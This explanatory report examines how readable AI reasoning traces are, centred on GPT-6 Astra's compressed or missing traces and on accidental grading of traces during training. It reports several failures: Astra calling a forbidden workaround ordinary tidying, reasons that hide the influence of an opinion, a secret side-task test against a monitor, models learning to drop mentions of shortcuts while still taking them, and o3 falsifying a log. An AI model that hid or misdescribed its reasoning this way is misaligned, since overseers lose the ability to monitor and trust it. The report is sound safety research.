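The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, includes findings from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The Institute found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its testers could generally understand the raw traces but came across more unclear phrases. They expected context to explain some of these, such as labels from OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, but not all. These findings come from single exchanges, but the testers also had early signs that the reasoning may be less legible in the later turns of a long task.

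This is direct evidence of denser wording in a leading model, from testers outside the company. However, the published summary doesn't include the surprisal of the traces or the unclear phrases, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from dropped words, which a reader can restore, and how much from altered meanings.

Some of the terseness predates Astra. In one of the card's examples, GPT-5.5 begins its reasoning with "We need answer multiple choice," which omits words that any reader can fill in. On the same physics question, Sol switched from prose to a line of symbols, while Astra wrote complete sentences. However, OpenAI had told all three models to alternate capital and lowercase letters, so none of these traces shows the model's usual style.

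A trace can shrink because its wording becomes denser or because the model leaves out steps. For example, a model working out 17 × 24 may leave out the intermediate products, 340 and 68, because it can now do those steps in one forward pass.

OpenAI and the Institute both tested Astra without a reasoning trace. OpenAI found that it could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks that require an immediate number, where the model cannot write its working in the answer either. The Institute measured the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. On competition mathematics without a trace, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its figure.

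*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately supports the size of the jump, using a wider set of tasks that includes puzzles and chains of look-ups in which each answer leads to the next question. It gives a range for the horizon, probably 15 to 40 minutes and at the widest 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from models released up to April 2026, that the horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

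The tests with no trace show that Astra can do work inside the network that its predecessors had to write out. They don't prove that it does so when it is free to write a trace, but OpenAI's other results point that way. Astra's traces are shorter than Sol's at the same effort setting and are more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely to put its reasoning into words and has less need to. A length penalty could also produce short traces, and the tests with no trace help explain how Astra can do without longer ones.

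The cause of this new ability is less certain. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's architecture reuses layers, a method called recurrent depth. If a 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers three times instead of once, each token gets the equivalent of 100 layers. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, the longest hidden chain of operations in the earlier example would then grow from 4,860 to 8,100, with no extra tokens in the trace.

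Astra is also better at controlling what its traces contain, and OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain this. That statement doesn't cover Astra's shorter traces or its ability to work without a trace. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI has publicly gone further, attributing the general decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture. He could be right, because training can teach a network to use its existing layers better, and earlier models were already improving at answering without a trace.

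If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as OpenAI's chief scientist has said, a complete move to hidden reasoning is very unlikely. But that range doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol, the model it replaced. OpenAI could measure how much recurrent depth contributes by training two models that differ only in whether they repeat layers, then testing both without traces. Until it publishes a comparison like that, the evidence supports only the claim that some reasoning has moved from tokens into hidden computation, and that recurrent depth may account for part of the move.

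Readers lose information mostly because Astra's traces are shorter. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, Astra's disadvantage against Sol largely disappeared in several tests, including one on whether the model noticed missing evidence in a health question. Two other problems would remain even if Astra wrote as much as Sol. In another health test, an opinion in the question shifted Astra's answers, but even in its longer traces it gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. In a test with impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more plainly called it a way round the rule.

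Neither problem amounts to a private code. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. In the main experiment, OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing a programming job. Astra could solve the problems, which normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always noticed the mathematics. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier. Still, when Astra couldn't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, that reasoning remained recognisable.

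### Training on traces by accident

To learn what outcome rewards do by themselves, researchers need a model whose traces never affected its reward. Leading developers have had trouble providing one. OpenAI discovered in 2026 that some of the models grading its recent systems had access to the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined OpenAI's account. The affected graders scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made similar but larger mistakes, exposing traces in 8% of the training episodes for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early Mythos model.

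OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm. Seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

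The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare remarks. Suppose a training run has 100 million attempts, graders see the trace in 1.5% of them, and one in 1,000 of those traces mentions a goal the developers would object to. The graders would see 1,500 such remarks. If they gave those attempts lower scores, the model might learn to omit the remarks without changing the rest of its writing or its average monitorability. The reviewer thought it unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, that the accident had suppressed such remarks.

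Training can also affect the trace indirectly. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, so a new model can inherit habits from traces that were once graded or had already drifted. Rewarding a certain style in the final answer can also bring that style into the trace, because the same weights produce both. The reviewer thinks these two effects may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

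They also make the argument about o3 harder to settle. Anthropic has said that it used to train directly on traces and stopped with Claude 4.5, though newer models still began by imitating older models' traces. The newer models' traces are legible, which nostalgebraist takes as a sign that a good start is enough and Schoen takes as a lasting effect of the earlier pressure. Because of the later accidents, Claude isn't a clean test of either view. Astra may be a cleaner one, since OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading acted directly on its traces, but inheritance or spillover could still have shaped them.

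OpenAI warns that training against unwanted reasoning in a trace may make a model better at avoiding detection. Suppose developers penalize a model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task, and mistakenly apply the penalty to its trace as well. The model could then reduce its penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts, while still taking just as many.

Its traces would have lost content, not redundancy. If a model writes that it will copy the expected output instead of computing it, a reader usually couldn't have guessed this from the rest of the trace. Readers can restore a missing "the", but they would have no sign that this sentence had been deleted. The remaining text could be as long, as grammatical and as repetitive as before, so measurements of length or surprisal might hardly change.

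A drop in metagaming in a model's traces can also have a benign explanation. In the test where o3 could falsify a log, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of traces late in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI studied, and in 2.7% of traces from the released model. The rate of misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Safety training may have given the model better reasons for behaving well, or it may have taught the model to keep its reasoning about graders out of the trace. When OpenAI published these figures, it was still looking for a way to distinguish between these explanations.
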